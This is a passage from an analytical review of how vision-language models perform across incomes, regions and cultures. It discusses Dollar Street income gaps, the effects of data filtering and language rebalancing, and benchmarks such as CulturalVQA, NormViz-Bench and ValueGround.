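| Dollar Street, identifying the country | 24.2% to 27.9% | 35.9% to 41.7% | 40.9% to 46.3% |
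| Dollar Street, naming the object | 48.1% to 48.4% | 51.9% to 51.0% | 51.4% to 52.7% |
| ImageNet | 60.6% to 61.0% | 70.3% to 71.5% | 74.4% to 75.1% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that training on the larger dataset significantly improves performance on tests of cultural diversity but not on standard Western tests. However, their significance test combines geolocalization with object naming, and most of the gain is in geolocalization. Accuracy at naming household objects changed about as little as ImageNet accuracy. It rose slightly more than ImageNet accuracy for the huge model but fell slightly for the large one.

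An encoder can learn to tell a Kenyan kitchen from a Peruvian one by its tiles, paint or sockets and still fail to recognize the stove. Geolocalization is therefore a good test of whether the training data included varied places, but a poor measure of how accurately the encoder recognizes objects in those places.

Wang and colleagues also write that the larger dataset reduces disparities, but their Dollar Street figures do not support this for income. The table gives the income gap in points.

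| Model | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.5 | 29.9 | 29.0 |
| Large | 29.7 | 29.8 | 30.4 |
| Huge | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.1 |

The accuracy gap between the richest and poorest homes narrowed steadily only for the base model. Training the huge model on a hundred times as many distinct pairs raised its accuracy from 32.3% to 34.1% for the poorest homes and from 64.5% to 66.1% for the richest, so the gap stayed at about 32 percentage points.

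The evidence for the claim is stronger for regions. On GeoDE, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst regions shrank at every model size when the data grew from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs, for example from 4.0 to 2.8 points for the large model. These differences were already small, because the models named over 88% of objects correctly in every region.

Wang and colleagues also connected the large encoders to a language model, using Google's PaliGemma design, and tested the result on about 40 tasks such as captioning and answering questions about pictures. More varied data did not consistently improve the results. None of the tasks separated pictures by household income, so the experiment cannot show whether an income gap in the encoder carries over to an assistant built on it.

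### What quality filters do to rich and poor homes

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues compared three datasets of 5 billion pairs. The first was a random sample of English pairs. The second contained English pairs chosen with OpenAI's CLIP, and the third contained pairs chosen with a filter the team had trained on web data. The table shows the large model's accuracy after it had seen 30 billion pairs, with gaps calculated before rounding.

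| Dataset | Poorest homes | Richest homes | Income gap | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered English | 33.0% | 65.7% | 32.7 points | 55.8% |
| CLIP filter | 32.1% | 62.2% | 30.1 points | 53.6% |
| Team's own filter | 33.3% | 67.3% | 33.9 points | 29.8% |

The CLIP filter narrowed the income gap because it lowered the model's accuracy on pictures from every income band, most of all the richest. The team's own filter widened the gap but improved accuracy in every band. Comparing only the gaps would make the CLIP filter look fairer, even though it left the model less accurate on pictures from the poorest households.

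Wang and colleagues conclude that quality filters harm cultural diversity. Both filters reduced accuracy on landmarks and geolocalization, and the team's own filter reduced it severely. But the results for household objects depend on the filter, and they don't support a general rule that filtering hurts performance on images from poor homes.

Pouget and colleagues also tried a filter trained on worldwide data, which removed about 60% of the pairs. Translated worldwide data still beat English data by 2.2 points on Dollar Street, and its deficit on ImageNet shrank to 0.6 points. They trained only one model on each dataset, so the smaller deficit may be due to chance. If it holds up, filtering without bias toward any language would remove much of the reason to keep only English data.

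### Giving rare languages more weight

Dropping the English filter does not make a dataset representative. In the 100-billion-pair version of WebLI, 35.4% of pages are in English, 8.8% in Japanese, 8.2% in Spanish and 7.0% in Russian. Only 0.27% are in Hindi, slightly less than the share in Norwegian, although Hindi has roughly a hundred times as many speakers. Bengali accounts for 0.11%, Swahili for 0.05% and Maori for 0.001%.

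Wang and colleagues took seven languages that together made up 0.8% of the training data (Bengali, Filipino, Hebrew, Hindi, Maori, Swahili and Telugu) and raised each to 1%. Swahili image-text pairs then appeared about 22 times as often as before, and Maori pairs about a thousand times as often.

For the large model trained on the full dataset, accuracy at matching pictures with captions in these languages rose from 25.0% to 29.9%, while the other languages lost about 0.3 points. On Dollar Street, the income gap fell from 30.4 to 27.8 points, mostly because accuracy dropped by 1.7 points for the richest homes. It rose by 0.9 points for the poorest. When the same experiment was run with 1 billion and 10 billion pairs, accuracy for the poorest homes fell by 1.0 and 1.5 points, respectively. Giving rare languages extra weight clearly improves caption matching in those languages, but there is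 no reliable sign that it improves accuracy on pictures from poor homes.

### What SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP 2 changed

SigLIP 2's training mixture of 90% English and 10% non-English pages follows Pouget and colleagues' recommendation. Its developers also changed the training method by teaching the model to write captions and fill in hidden parts of pictures, so comparing it with the original SigLIP does not isolate the effect of the data.

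The results resemble those from the larger WebLI dataset. For the large version at its lowest resolution, *SigLIP 2* reports that accuracy at identifying GeoDE regions rose from 36.2% to 44.4%. Dollar Street accuracy rose from 52.1% to 55.2%, but the income gap narrowed only from 32.0 to 31.1 points. The paper describes the benefits by income level and region as very minor or absent.

It also gives figures for mSigLIP, a version of the original SigLIP trained on multilingual data. mSigLIP's income gap was 31.6 points, compared with 30.5 for an English-trained SigLIP of about the same size, and its Dollar Street accuracy was slightly lower (54.2% against 55.1%). This agrees with Pouget and colleagues' finding that worldwide data without translation barely helped on Dollar Street.

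MetaCLIP 2 changes the data more, by dropping the English filter altogether. Wang and colleagues say its results are consistent with their own finding that rebalancing languages improves multilingual performance overall. But multilingual tests may be a poor measure of how well models handle unfamiliar objects. One of the most common, Crossmodal-3600, has 100 pictures for each of 36 languages. Pouget and colleagues found no significant difference on it between models trained on English data and models trained on worldwide data when the captions were in English. They think tourists took most of the pictures from non-Western countries. Of the 100 pictures from the Arab world, 12 show cars.

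### Costs and effects compared

The table sets the main changes side by side. ImageNet changes are in percentage points.

| Change to the data | Study and model | Income gap | ImageNet | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated worldwide pairs replace English ones | Pouget and colleagues, base | 32.5 to 27.4 | −2.1 | Billions of captions to translate |
| A hundred times as many distinct pairs | Wang and colleagues, huge | 32.2 to 32.1 | +4.7 | A vast collection effort |
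| CLIP filter on English pairs | Wang and colleagues, large | 32.7 to 30.1 | +0.4 | Lower accuracy in every income band |
| More weight for seven rare languages | Wang and colleagues, large | 30.4 to 27.8 | −0.3 | Lower accuracy in richer homes |
| 10% non-English pages and new training methods | *SigLIP 2*, large | 32.0 to 31.1 | +2.0 | A more complex training process |

The evidence is strongest for translated worldwide data. It produced the largest change, and its comparison is the only one of these with three runs per dataset on Dollar Street. Once the captions are translated, training takes no more compute than it does with English data. The other reductions in the gap between richer and poorer homes could be due to chance, given about a thousand pictures per income band, and two of them came largely from lower accuracy on pictures from richer homes.

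### Why most of the income gap remains

None of these remedies selects by household income, so pictures of ordinary kitchens in poor homes probably remain scarce. Dropping the English filter on WebLI adds about 65 times as many pages in Japanese, Spanish, Russian and German as in Hindi, Bengali and Swahili. Most of those pages probably come from rich or middle-income countries, which would explain why models improve so much more at recognizing landmarks than at recognizing household objects in poor homes.

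Better training data also cannot correct Dollar Street's labels, some of which fit poor homes badly. Suppose a model names 65% of correctly labeled objects in both rich and poor homes. If 5% of the labels are wrong for rich homes and 30% for poor ones, the model would score about 62% on rich homes and 46% on poor ones, a 16-point gap with no difference in ability. These error rates are invented, but at such rates the labels alone would account for about half of a 32-point gap. Better training data cannot recover details that a dark or obstructed photograph does not show, either.

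None of these experiments tests economic skew directly, by varying only the household incomes in the training pictures while holding languages and countries fixed. The closest evidence comes from Richards and colleagues, who retrained a classifier's last layer on Dollar Street pictures and cut its regional disparity by about two thirds. But the classifier was partly learning the dataset's peculiar labels, and they measured disparity by region, not income. Adding many more pictures from poor homes might still close much of the gap, but developers cannot simply select such pictures because web datasets do not record household income.

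### Language as a stand-in for place or income

Language is a reasonable proxy for place when a country or region has its own widely used language. Including images with Japanese captions, for example, adds pictures from Japan, and the gains on landmarks and geolocalization show that models learn from such pictures.

It works much less well for Africa, where many people write captions in English, French, Arabic or Portuguese. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, accuracy improved most on African pictures, although African languages were only a small fraction of the training set. The extra pairs came mainly from European languages, and Europe had the second-largest gain. Some of the useful pictures may have been African ones with French or Portuguese captions. Or a more varied dataset may simply improve accuracy most where it was lowest.

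Giving Swahili more weight in training had no clear effect on accuracy for African pictures. In Wang and colleagues' results for the large model, accuracy on GeoDE's African pictures fell from 93.5% to 92.5% with the full dataset and rose from 91.8% to 92.2% with 10 billion pairs. This is unsurprising, since most of those pictures come from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa, where few people speak Swahili.

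Language is a poor proxy for income. Two of the seven languages that Wang and colleagues boosted, Hebrew and Maori, are spoken mainly in Israel and New Zealand, which are rich countries. Within a country, people who publish web pages in a local language are probably better off than most of its speakers. A Hindi caption may well describe a furniture shop's picture of a modern kitchen in Delhi. A developer who wants pictures from poor homes would probably have to pay people to take them, as Gapminder did with some of the photographers for Dollar Street.

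## Tests of scene interpretation across cultures

In tests of scene interpretation, a model usually answers questions about a picture. This requires knowledge of local customs as well as the ability to recognise what is visible. For example, a model may correctly identify a red dress and a cloth over a woman's face but fail to identify her as a bride. A model may have learned much of its knowledge of customs from text.

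### Weddings, parties and customers

*Broaden the Vision* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced GD-VCR, an early test of this kind. It has 886 multiple-choice questions about 328 images, mainly stills from films and television series. People familiar with each region wrote the questions. One question is why a person looks so happy, and the answer is that she is watching a wedding. Yin and colleagues tested two models, VisualBERT and ViLBERT, after training both on similar questions about mostly Western films. They also tested people living in the United Kingdom and the United States.

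| Region | Questions | VisualBERT | ViLBERT | British and American people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 275 | 64.4% | 67.3% | 91.2% |
| South Asia | 221 | 54.9% | 63.6% | 93.0% |
| Africa | 108 | 47.5% | 59.7% | 87.9% |
| East Asia | 282 | 45.5% | 50.2% | 83.1% |

Both models did worst on East Asian scenes, 17 to 19 points below their Western scores. The British and American participants were also less accurate on these scenes, but by only 8 points. ViLBERT's gap for Africa could be due to chance, since there were only 108 African questions. A text-only model scored between 33% and 37% in every region, so the regional gaps don't come from Western answers being easier to guess from their wording.

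VisualBERT's gap was between 8 and 24 points for scenes that differ a lot between regions, such as weddings, religious events and festivals, and about 1 point or less for parties, restaurants and students. The gap was also large for scenes with customers. Yin and colleagues suggest this is because the Asian customers were often buying from street traders, while the Western ones were in supermarkets and restaurants.

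To separate recognition from interpretation, the researchers wrote 86 extra questions that required only recognition, such as what someone is wearing. VisualBERT's accuracy was 9 points lower for African images than for Western ones on these questions, and 26 points lower on the harder questions about the same images. The researchers conclude that the model's main weakness is reasoning about unfamiliar scenes. The results for East and South Asia show the same pattern, but there were only 22 recognition questions for Africa and 22 for the West. The 17-point difference between the 9-point and 26-point gaps is about as large as its standard error.

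### How much comes from the text model

VisualBERT and ViLBERT date from 2019. The language models in current assistants were trained on far more text than any caption collection contains. *See It from My Perspective* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) examined how much the language model contributes to the difference between Western and East Asian results.

They used two tasks that they consider objective, naming Dollar Street objects and answering questions about pictures. The third was subjective: saying what emotion a work of art evokes. For this they used ArtELingo, a collection in which five English speakers and five Chinese speakers labelled each work. The labels included four positive emotions, such as awe, and four negative ones, such as fear. Ananthram and colleagues kept only works where at least three of the five speakers of a language chose the same emotion. Their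 measure of bias is a ratio:

$$\text{bias}=\frac{\text{score on Western examples}}{\text{score on East Asian examples}}$$

A ratio of 1 means equal performance, and 2 means the model scores twice as high on the Western examples. For the art task, "Western" and "East Asian" refer to the annotators' language, since Western artists made most of the works.

The first tests covered six existing models, and more than 90% of the ratios were above 1. With English prompts, the ratios for object naming ranged from 1.09 to 1.19. Prompting in Chinese reduced the bias in only 15 of 30 comparisons.

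The ratios for question answering probably overstate the bias, because many of the Western questions came from a different and easier test. One Western question is about how a cake is decorated, while an East Asian one requires the name of youtiao, a fried dough stick. When Ananthram and colleagues added questions from Spain, France, Ireland and Norway, written for the same test as the East Asian ones, one model's Western score fell from 64% to 52%. The difference in difficulty matters less when comparing two models on the same questions.

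To find out what causes the bias, they trained six models of their own, all with the same CLIP image encoder and the same collection of pictures. Three used Llama 2, a language model whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. The other three used Baichuan 2, whose training text was a balanced mix of the two languages. Both language models were trained on about 2 trillion tokens. Each was then trained to use the encoder's output in three versions, with captions in English, in Chinese or half in each. The table gives the bias ratios for models with captions in the same language as the prompt.

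| Task | English prompts, Llama 2 | English prompts, Baichuan 2 | Chinese prompts, Llama 2 | Chinese prompts, Baichuan 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects | 1.11 | 1.08 | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| Answering questions | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.29 | 1.16 |
| Emotions, all works | 2.20 | 1.98 | 1.82 | 1.16 |
| Emotions, works with opposite readings | 3.45 | 2.71 | 2.47 | 1.23 |

The last row covers works that evoked a positive emotion in most English speakers and a negative one in most Chinese speakers, or the reverse.

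With English prompts, the more balanced language model reduced the bias on all works from 2.20 to 1.98. This reduction is statistically significant but removes less than a fifth of the excess over 1. Agreement with the Chinese speakers rose only from 13.3% to 14.7%, and random guessing among eight emotions would give 12.5%. The paper describes the larger fall, from 3.45 to 2.71, as significant, but its p-value of 0.081 is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

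The effect was much larger with Chinese prompts. Agreement with the Chinese speakers rose from 13% with Llama 2 to 32% with Baichuan 2. In question answering, the improvement was significant only in a narrower comparison between English-speaking countries and China, where the ratio fell from 1.50 to 1.17.

Since the encoder and the pictures were the same, a difference in image data cannot explain these improvements. More Chinese text would have helped an assistant that misjudged Chinese viewers' reactions, though someone who saw only its errors might blame a shortage of Chinese photographs. Image data could still cause other failures. Changing the language model made no significant difference to object naming, which probably depends more on the encoder and the pictures it learned from.

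Language is the most likely explanation for the difference, but the experiment doesn't fully isolate it, because Llama 2 and Baichuan 2 differ in other ways. Baichuan 2's vocabulary is about four times as large as Llama 2's, and its developers disclosed little about the kinds of text it was trained on or how they tuned it to people's preferences.

Ananthram and colleagues also looked for signs of each language inside the models using the logit lens, a technique that translates the numbers in a model's intermediate layers into the words they most resemble. In Llama 2, nearly all of these words were English, even when the model was answering in Chinese. In one layer of Baichuan 2, they found about 17,000 English words and 10,000 Chinese ones. This suggests that Baichuan 2 uses Chinese associations when it interprets a picture. But Llama 2's vocabulary probably contains few whole Chinese words,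 so the technique might miss Chinese associations in that model.

Training on bilingual captions did not have the same benefit as using a bilingual language model. With Baichuan 2 and English prompts, replacing the English captions with a mix of English and Chinese ones raised the bias in the art task from 1.98 to 3.39. The Chinese captions were machine translations of English ones, so the result is weak evidence about captions written by Chinese speakers. *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports that multilingual image-text training hardly changed scores on a test of cultural questions. One model scored between 47.8% and 49.0% regardless of the training languages.

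### Questions written by local people

A film still can test whether a model recognises a wedding, but not whether it knows what people in a particular culture eat, wear or do at one. *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding* (Awal, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) presents CulturalVQA, a test for which people from 11 countries wrote questions about images. They were asked for questions that would be easy for someone from their own culture and hard for outsiders. For example, one question asks for the name of the pot in a picture of a woman making Ethiopian coffee (a jebena). Models answer in their own words, and GPT-4 compares each answer with those of up to five local people. The table gives scores in eight of the countries for GPT-4o and for InternVL 1.5, the best open model on average.

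| Country | GPT-4o | InternVL 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 76.4% | 52.5% |
| Canada | 72.0% | 67.5% |
| India | 69.7% | 53.9% |
| United States | 66.8% | 71.4% |
| Germany | 61.5% | 48.7% |
| Ethiopia | 56.4% | 26.6% |
| Rwanda | 46.4% | 28.7% |
| Nigeria | 43.3% | 33.9% |

GPT-4o scored lowest on the three African countries, but it did better on Brazil and India than on Germany, so the results don't divide neatly into Western and non-Western. Each country has its own set of questions, and some sets are easier. Awal and colleagues suspect that many of the Brazilian questions needed only a rough understanding of the picture. The German scores are also uncertain. They are all multiples of 1/39, which suggests that there were only 39 German questions.

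Awal and colleagues also measured how often local people's answers matched those of others from the same country. Nigerians matched one another 62% of the time and Rwandans 56%, compared with more than 80% for Iranians. Awal and colleagues attribute the low figures partly to cultural diversity within Nigeria and Rwanda.

GPT-4o scored 29 points lower on Nigeria than on Canada. It was about 18 points below local people on Nigeria and less than 7 points below them on Canada. Canadians' agreement with one another was therefore between 72% and 79%, which is 10 to 17 points higher than Nigerians'. This difference may account for between a third and three fifths of the 29-point gap. The rest is better evidence that GPT-4o knew less about Nigeria. This calculation is rough because only questions with at least three answers counted towards the human figures.

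*CVQA* (Romero, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) is broader, with about 10,000 multiple-choice questions from 30 countries. GPT-5 scored 74.7% on CVQA without being told the country, according to *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* (2025). The earlier best that paper uses for comparison, 48.7%, came from InstructBLIP, an open model. The best open models already lagged well behind closed ones on CVQA, as *When Continue Learning Meets Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025) notes, so the real improvement was smaller than 26 points. The overall average also doesn't show whether the differences between countries have narrowed.

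Newer tests still show large differences between countries. In *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered 95.3% of picture questions about China correctly and 67.4% of those about Algeria. Grouping both countries as "non-Western" would hide that difference. *ValueGround* (2026), which tests whether models can link pictures to the values common in a country, reports average accuracy of 68.8% for the United States and 58.1% for Mexico. The six models it tested include Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini.

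A model can also score low because it is weak in the language of the questions. *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge* (2025) reports that its model scored 74.8% in French and 31.3% in Amharic on ALM-bench, a cultural test in many languages. These scores alone don't show whether the model has learned less about Ethiopia or just processes Amharic poorly.

Tonja, Anand and colleagues (2026) designed *Afri-MCQA* to help separate these explanations. Native speakers living in 12 African countries wrote about 7,500 question-answer pairs in 15 languages, with English versions of the same questions. Some small open models got almost nothing right when they had to answer open-ended questions in an African language. They did better in English, even on text-only tests that needed little cultural knowledge, so language was part of the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed about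 equally well in English and the African languages, and far better than the open models.

Every model, including Gemini, did much worse when it had to produce an answer than when it could choose from four. Tonja and colleagues take this as a sign that generating cultural knowledge is harder for models than recognising it. But open-ended questions are harder on most subjects, and random guessing gets about a quarter of four-choice questions right. Afri-MCQA has no Western questions for comparison, so it can show that a model does badly on African scenes, but not that it does worse on them than on others.

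### When people see different things

These tests treat local people's answers as the standard, but people from different cultures sometimes describe the same picture differently. In a 2001 study, Takahiko Masuda and Richard Nisbett showed animated underwater scenes to Japanese and American participants. The Japanese participants said more about the background and the relationships between things than the Americans did.

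Berger and Ponti (2024), in *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions*, looked for such differences on a larger scale, using captions of the same 3,600 photographs in 31 languages. They calculated the proportion of captions that mention each kind of thing visible in a picture. In one photograph of a Balinese performance, both Indonesian captions mention dancers, but only one of the three Dutch captions does. Writers in every language tended to mention people, animals and food. Mentions of the sky, plants and mountains varied most.

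Each language had only two annotators, so some of the variation may come from personal habits. Berger and Ponti therefore separately compared English and Japanese captions for about 120,000 pictures, each with about five captions in each language. The Japanese captions mentioned clothing about twice as often, while the English ones mentioned buildings and furniture about 1.4 times as often. Culture may not fully explain these differences either, because only the English writers were told to leave out unimportant details.

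*Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) reports a case in which English-speaking annotators described a woman taking a photograph as "Asian" and Chinese annotators described her as "middle-aged". A test that scores captions by their similarity to the English ones would penalise the Chinese description, although both may be accurate. Such differences can also affect training, because a contrastive model trained on a balanced set of photographs with only English captions would still learn mainly what English speakers notice.

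People who agree on what a picture shows can still disagree about how good it is. Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Jury Duty*, had five American and five Chinese raters answer evaluative questions about 626 AI-generated images of food, fashion and architecture. One example is food from a convenience store, which Americans tend to associate with low quality and Chinese people tend to associate with fresh, reliable meals. Raters within each group gave similar evaluations, and the two groups largely agreed on how American or Chinese each scene was. But the correlation between the groups' evaluations was −0.12, and their ratings differed by an average of 1.77 points on a five-point scale.

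These figures show that Americans can agree with one another, and Chinese people with one another, while the two groups disagree. An average of their ratings could then describe an opinion that hardly anyone in either group holds. Lee and colleagues wrote questions that they expected to be contestable, so the figures don't measure how often the two groups disagree in general.

Lee and colleagues also tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. On average, the models' ratings were 1.03 points away from those of the Chinese raters and 1.37 points from those of the American ones. Much of this apparent leaning toward the Chinese raters arose because the models tended to avoid ratings of 1 and 2, and the Chinese raters usually rated the contested items higher than the Americans did. A model can therefore match one group's ratings without having learned that group's standards. Some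 of the leaning remained when the prompt told the models to answer as Americans. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a model's agreement with each group separately.

### What counts as an error

A model that calls a jebena a teapot has made an error, because local people know the pot by its own name. A model's answer is less clearly wrong when local people disagree with one another. If Rwandans match one another only 56% of the time, another Rwandan might accept some of the answers that count against a model.

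It fits emotional reactions to art even less well. If most English speakers find a painting peaceful and most Chinese speakers find it frightening, a model that labels it peaceful differs from the Chinese speakers without misinterpreting the painting. No single answer can match both groups on such works, so a bias ratio of 1 would mean only that the model's answers matched each group equally often, even if they rarely matched either. With English prompts, Llama 2's answers matched the English speakers on 25% of these works and the Chinese speakers on 7%, so about two thirds matched neither.

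A ratio of 1 may not be the right target either. A model might suit many users well by answering English prompts as English speakers would and Chinese prompts as Chinese speakers would, yet its ratio would be far from 1 in both languages. But many people in India and Nigeria write prompts in English, and a model that treated English as a sign of a Western viewer would serve them badly.

Testers can avoid part of this problem by naming the group in the question. "What emotion does this painting evoke?" has no single correct answer, but a survey can check the answer to "What emotion would most Chinese speakers report?", so a model that gets it wrong has made a factual error.

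## Tests of judging behaviour by local norms

Testers can also check normative judgments by naming a group. For example, they can ask a model whether most people in Japan would find a gift offensive, then compare its answer with those of Japanese people. These tests measure how well a model reports a country's norms, but they don't resolve the dispute among researchers over whether models should apply those norms.

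### Pairs of pictures that differ in one detail

*NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) presents NormViz-Bench, a set of 3,272 pairs of images about social norms in 16 countries. In one pair, a guest in Japan gives a ceramic plate decorated with koi. Four fish make the gift offensive because the Japanese word for "four" sounds like the word for "death", while three fish have no special meaning.

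The team turned written norms into pictures in four steps.

1. They collected 7,463 norms from three text-only tests. GPT-4o rated how clearly a picture could show each norm, and the team kept those that scored at least 7 out of 10 and merged duplicates.
2. GPT-4o described a scene that follows or breaks each norm, and a similar scene in which the norm doesn't apply.
3. Google's Imagen 3.0 generated pictures from these descriptions, and Gemini 2.0 Flash edited single details, such as the colour of a gift envelope. The team also searched DataComp's images for real photographs that fitted the descriptions.
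4. After automatic checks, people from each country examined the remaining 8,456 pairs.

The 212 annotators first had to label at least four of five trial pairs correctly. Three annotators examined each pair. They rated how well the pictures fitted their descriptions, labelled each picture as appropriate, inappropriate or benign (neutral), and confirmed that both pictures concerned the same norm. The team kept a pair only if a majority agreed on each label and the two labels differed. About 39% of pairs passed. This review lets local people overrule GPT-4o's mistakes about their country, but it can't recover norms that the text collections lacked or that an image generator couldn't draw.

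A model is given one picture at a time and the country's name, and chooses one of three labels. It gets credit only if it labels both pictures in a pair correctly. Otherwise, a model that called every plate of koi in Japan offensive would get credit for the four-fish plate without counting the fish.

A model that picks one of the three labels at random for each picture labels both pictures in a pair correctly 1/9 of the time, or about 11%. It can score higher by never guessing "offensive", because in 63.7% of the pairs one picture follows a norm and the other is neutral. Choosing at random between those two labels would get a quarter of these pairs right and none of the others, for a score of about 16%. Of the 21 models tested, 15 scored above 11% but only nine scored above 16%, two of them by less than half a point.

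The table gives the pair score for four models, then the F1 score (from 0 to 100) for each kind of picture.

| Model | Pairs right | Follows a norm | Offensive | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.3% | 66.8 | 53.8 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 23.0% | 60.3 | 13.8 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7% | 58.8 | 17.9 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4o | 16.3% | 61.8 | 20.5 | 42.3 |

Gemini 3 Flash had the best pair score, 25.3%, and was much better than the others at recognising offence. Pair scores tend to be lower than single-picture accuracy because both pictures must be labelled correctly. A model that labelled half of all single pictures correctly, with unrelated errors, would get 25% of pairs right.

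The labels may also cause some errors. Annotators chose between "appropriate" and "benign", while models chose between "meaningful/significant" and "benign/neutral". An ordinary polite greeting is appropriate, but a model could reasonably label it neutral. Nearly two thirds of the pairs depend on this distinction. The paper reports no score for individual people on the same task, so it is unclear how well a knowledgeable local would do.

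### The weakest countries

Models did worst on Kenya and India, where 17 of the 21 scored below their own average. The count was 16 for Indonesia and 15 each for China, Peru, the United States and Vietnam. Brazil, Argentina, Egypt and France were the easiest.

Yerukola and colleagues suggest that imbalanced training data causes these differences. The American result does not fit that explanation well, since the United States supplies more web pictures than almost any other country. However, only 92 pairs are American, compared with 410 from Vietnam, so the American scores have a standard error of about 4 points. The mix of pairs may also matter, because most models rarely recognise offence and would score lower on a country with more pictures of offensive behaviour.

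Countries are also a crude substitute for cultures. Only two of three online workers need to agree to set a label for all of India, although norms there differ by region, religion and class. A model that answered according to a Tamil custom could be marked wrong if the annotators came from Punjab.

### Separating seeing from knowing

A model may fail because it doesn't notice the fourth fish or because it doesn't know what four fish mean. To separate these causes, Yerukola and colleagues gave models the written description of each scene, first with the picture and then without it.

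| Model | Picture | Picture and description | Description only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.3% | 32.7% | 40.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7% | 37.8% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 23.0% | 30.8% | 32.7% |
| Average of 12 models | 18.5% | 27.5% | 32.4% |

GPT-5.2's score doubled when it was given the description instead of the picture, so part of its difficulty is in recognising what the picture shows. Models scored higher with the description alone than with both the description and the picture, which suggests that the picture made the task harder. But even the best score with descriptions alone was below 50%, and Yerukola and colleagues conclude that reasoning about norms is the largest obstacle.

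That conclusion is plausible, though the experiment doesn't fully separate the two causes. The descriptions are the prompts used to generate the pictures, and they single out the detail that matters, which makes the task easier. But they can also mislead, because annotators labelled the pictures rather than the descriptions, and the team kept pictures that only partly matched. If a picture contained something rude that the prompt didn't mention, a model given only the prompt couldn't have detected it.

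Real photographs were the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 score of 58.4 on generated pictures, 52.6 on edited ones and 37.0 on real photographs. People who use an assistant to understand their surroundings will mostly give it real photographs, but these are only 7.2% of the pairs, or about 15 per country, so the main score probably overstates how well these models would do in use. Generated pictures may also show an outsider's idea of a country, as Stable Diffusion's pictures of battered Indian cars did.

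### What fine-tuning taught

Yerukola and colleagues also built NormViz-Train, a training set of about 64,000 generated images. Its norms come from CANDLE, a collection of cultural statements extracted from web text. GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each image. The team removed norms that matched those in the test, but nobody checked the images by hand.

Training on this set raised the pair score of Qwen3-VL 4B, a small open model, from 14.9% to 27.7%, and raised the 8B version's from 19.6% to 26.7%. Both then scored higher than Gemini 3 Flash. The 4B model improved most, by 15 to 25 points, on countries in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, but its score on Argentina fell by 11.5 points. On real photographs, the 4B model's F1 score rose from 28.2 to 36.4.

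A further experiment casts doubt on how many norms the models learned. When the team trained both models on pictures of the same norms as the test, the 4B model scored 23.9%, compared with 23.2% after the same amount of training on other norms, and the 8B model scored 26.7%, compared with 24.5%. If ignorance of particular norms were the main problem, teaching those norms should have helped much more. The models may instead have learned how to use the three labels. The 4B model's F1 score rose from 41.3 to 62.6 on neutral pictures and from 12.1 to 29.8 on offensive ones, but hardly changed on pictures that follow a norm.

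### Survey answers turned into pictures

*ValueGround* uses questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about their beliefs. For each question, AI models planned and drew a neutral scene, then edited it into two pictures representing opposite answers. For a question about control over one's life, one picture shows a person steering a boat through waves and the other shows the person stranded, turning a wheel that has no effect. The researchers kept 224 of 290 questions and made two picture pairs for each. Six models then had to choose the answer typical of each of 13 countries, first from written options and then from pictures.

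The correct answer depends on the average response. If $n_r$ people in a country chose option number $r$, the average is

$$\bar u=\frac{\sum_r r\,n_r}{\sum_r n_r}$$

and the label is whichever end of the scale lies closer. This can produce odd labels. Suppose 30% of people answer 1 ("agree strongly"), 15% answer 2 ("agree"), 45% answer 3 ("disagree") and 10% answer 4 ("disagree strongly"). The average is 2.35, which is closer to 1 than to 4, so the country's label is "agree strongly" although 55% of people disagree.

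ValueGround measures whether a model can predict survey answers, which is only indirect evidence of whether it knows what behaviour is acceptable. Even a clear majority opinion isn't a norm, because people can hold a view privately and still expect others to disapprove of acting on it.

Random guessing would score 50%. The last two columns below cover only the cases in which a model correctly matched the written options to the pictures when given both.

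| Model | Text | Pictures | Text, matched cases | Pictures, matched cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 70.2% | 79.9% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 72.2% | 66.6% | 72.2% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 72.7% | 62.3% | 72.7% | 63.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 72.8% | 59.9% | 72.3% | 61.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.5% | 59.8% | 68.6% | 60.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.9% | 56.7% | 69.9% | 59.3% |
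| Average | 72.8% | 62.6% | 72.6% | 64.9% |

Average accuracy fell by 10.2 points with pictures, nearly half of the models' lead over guessing. In the matched cases, it still fell by 7.7 points. The researchers conclude that models have trouble applying what they know about a country to a picture, even when they can tell what the picture represents.

The control is weaker than it looks because a model that can't read the pictures still has an even chance of matching them correctly. Models matched 86.5% of pairs correctly. If the errors came from guessing, about as many guesses were right as wrong, so about one in six of the correct matches was luck. These lucky matches could account for up to 3.5 of the remaining 7.7 points. Matching is also easier than the main task, in which the model has to work out for itself what contrast the pictures represent. GPT-5.4 mini lost only about 2 points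 in the matched cases, so its main difficulty was probably reading the pictures.

Models often changed their answers when pictures replaced the written options, from 22.0% of the time for GPT-5.4 mini to 38.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. For example, Gemma 3 predicted from the written options that Brazilians would disagree that a wife earning more than her husband is almost certain to cause problems, but then chose a picture of a tense couple over one of a contented couple. Such changes were only slightly more common when a country's average lay near the middle of the scale, so ambiguous labels explain little of the effect.

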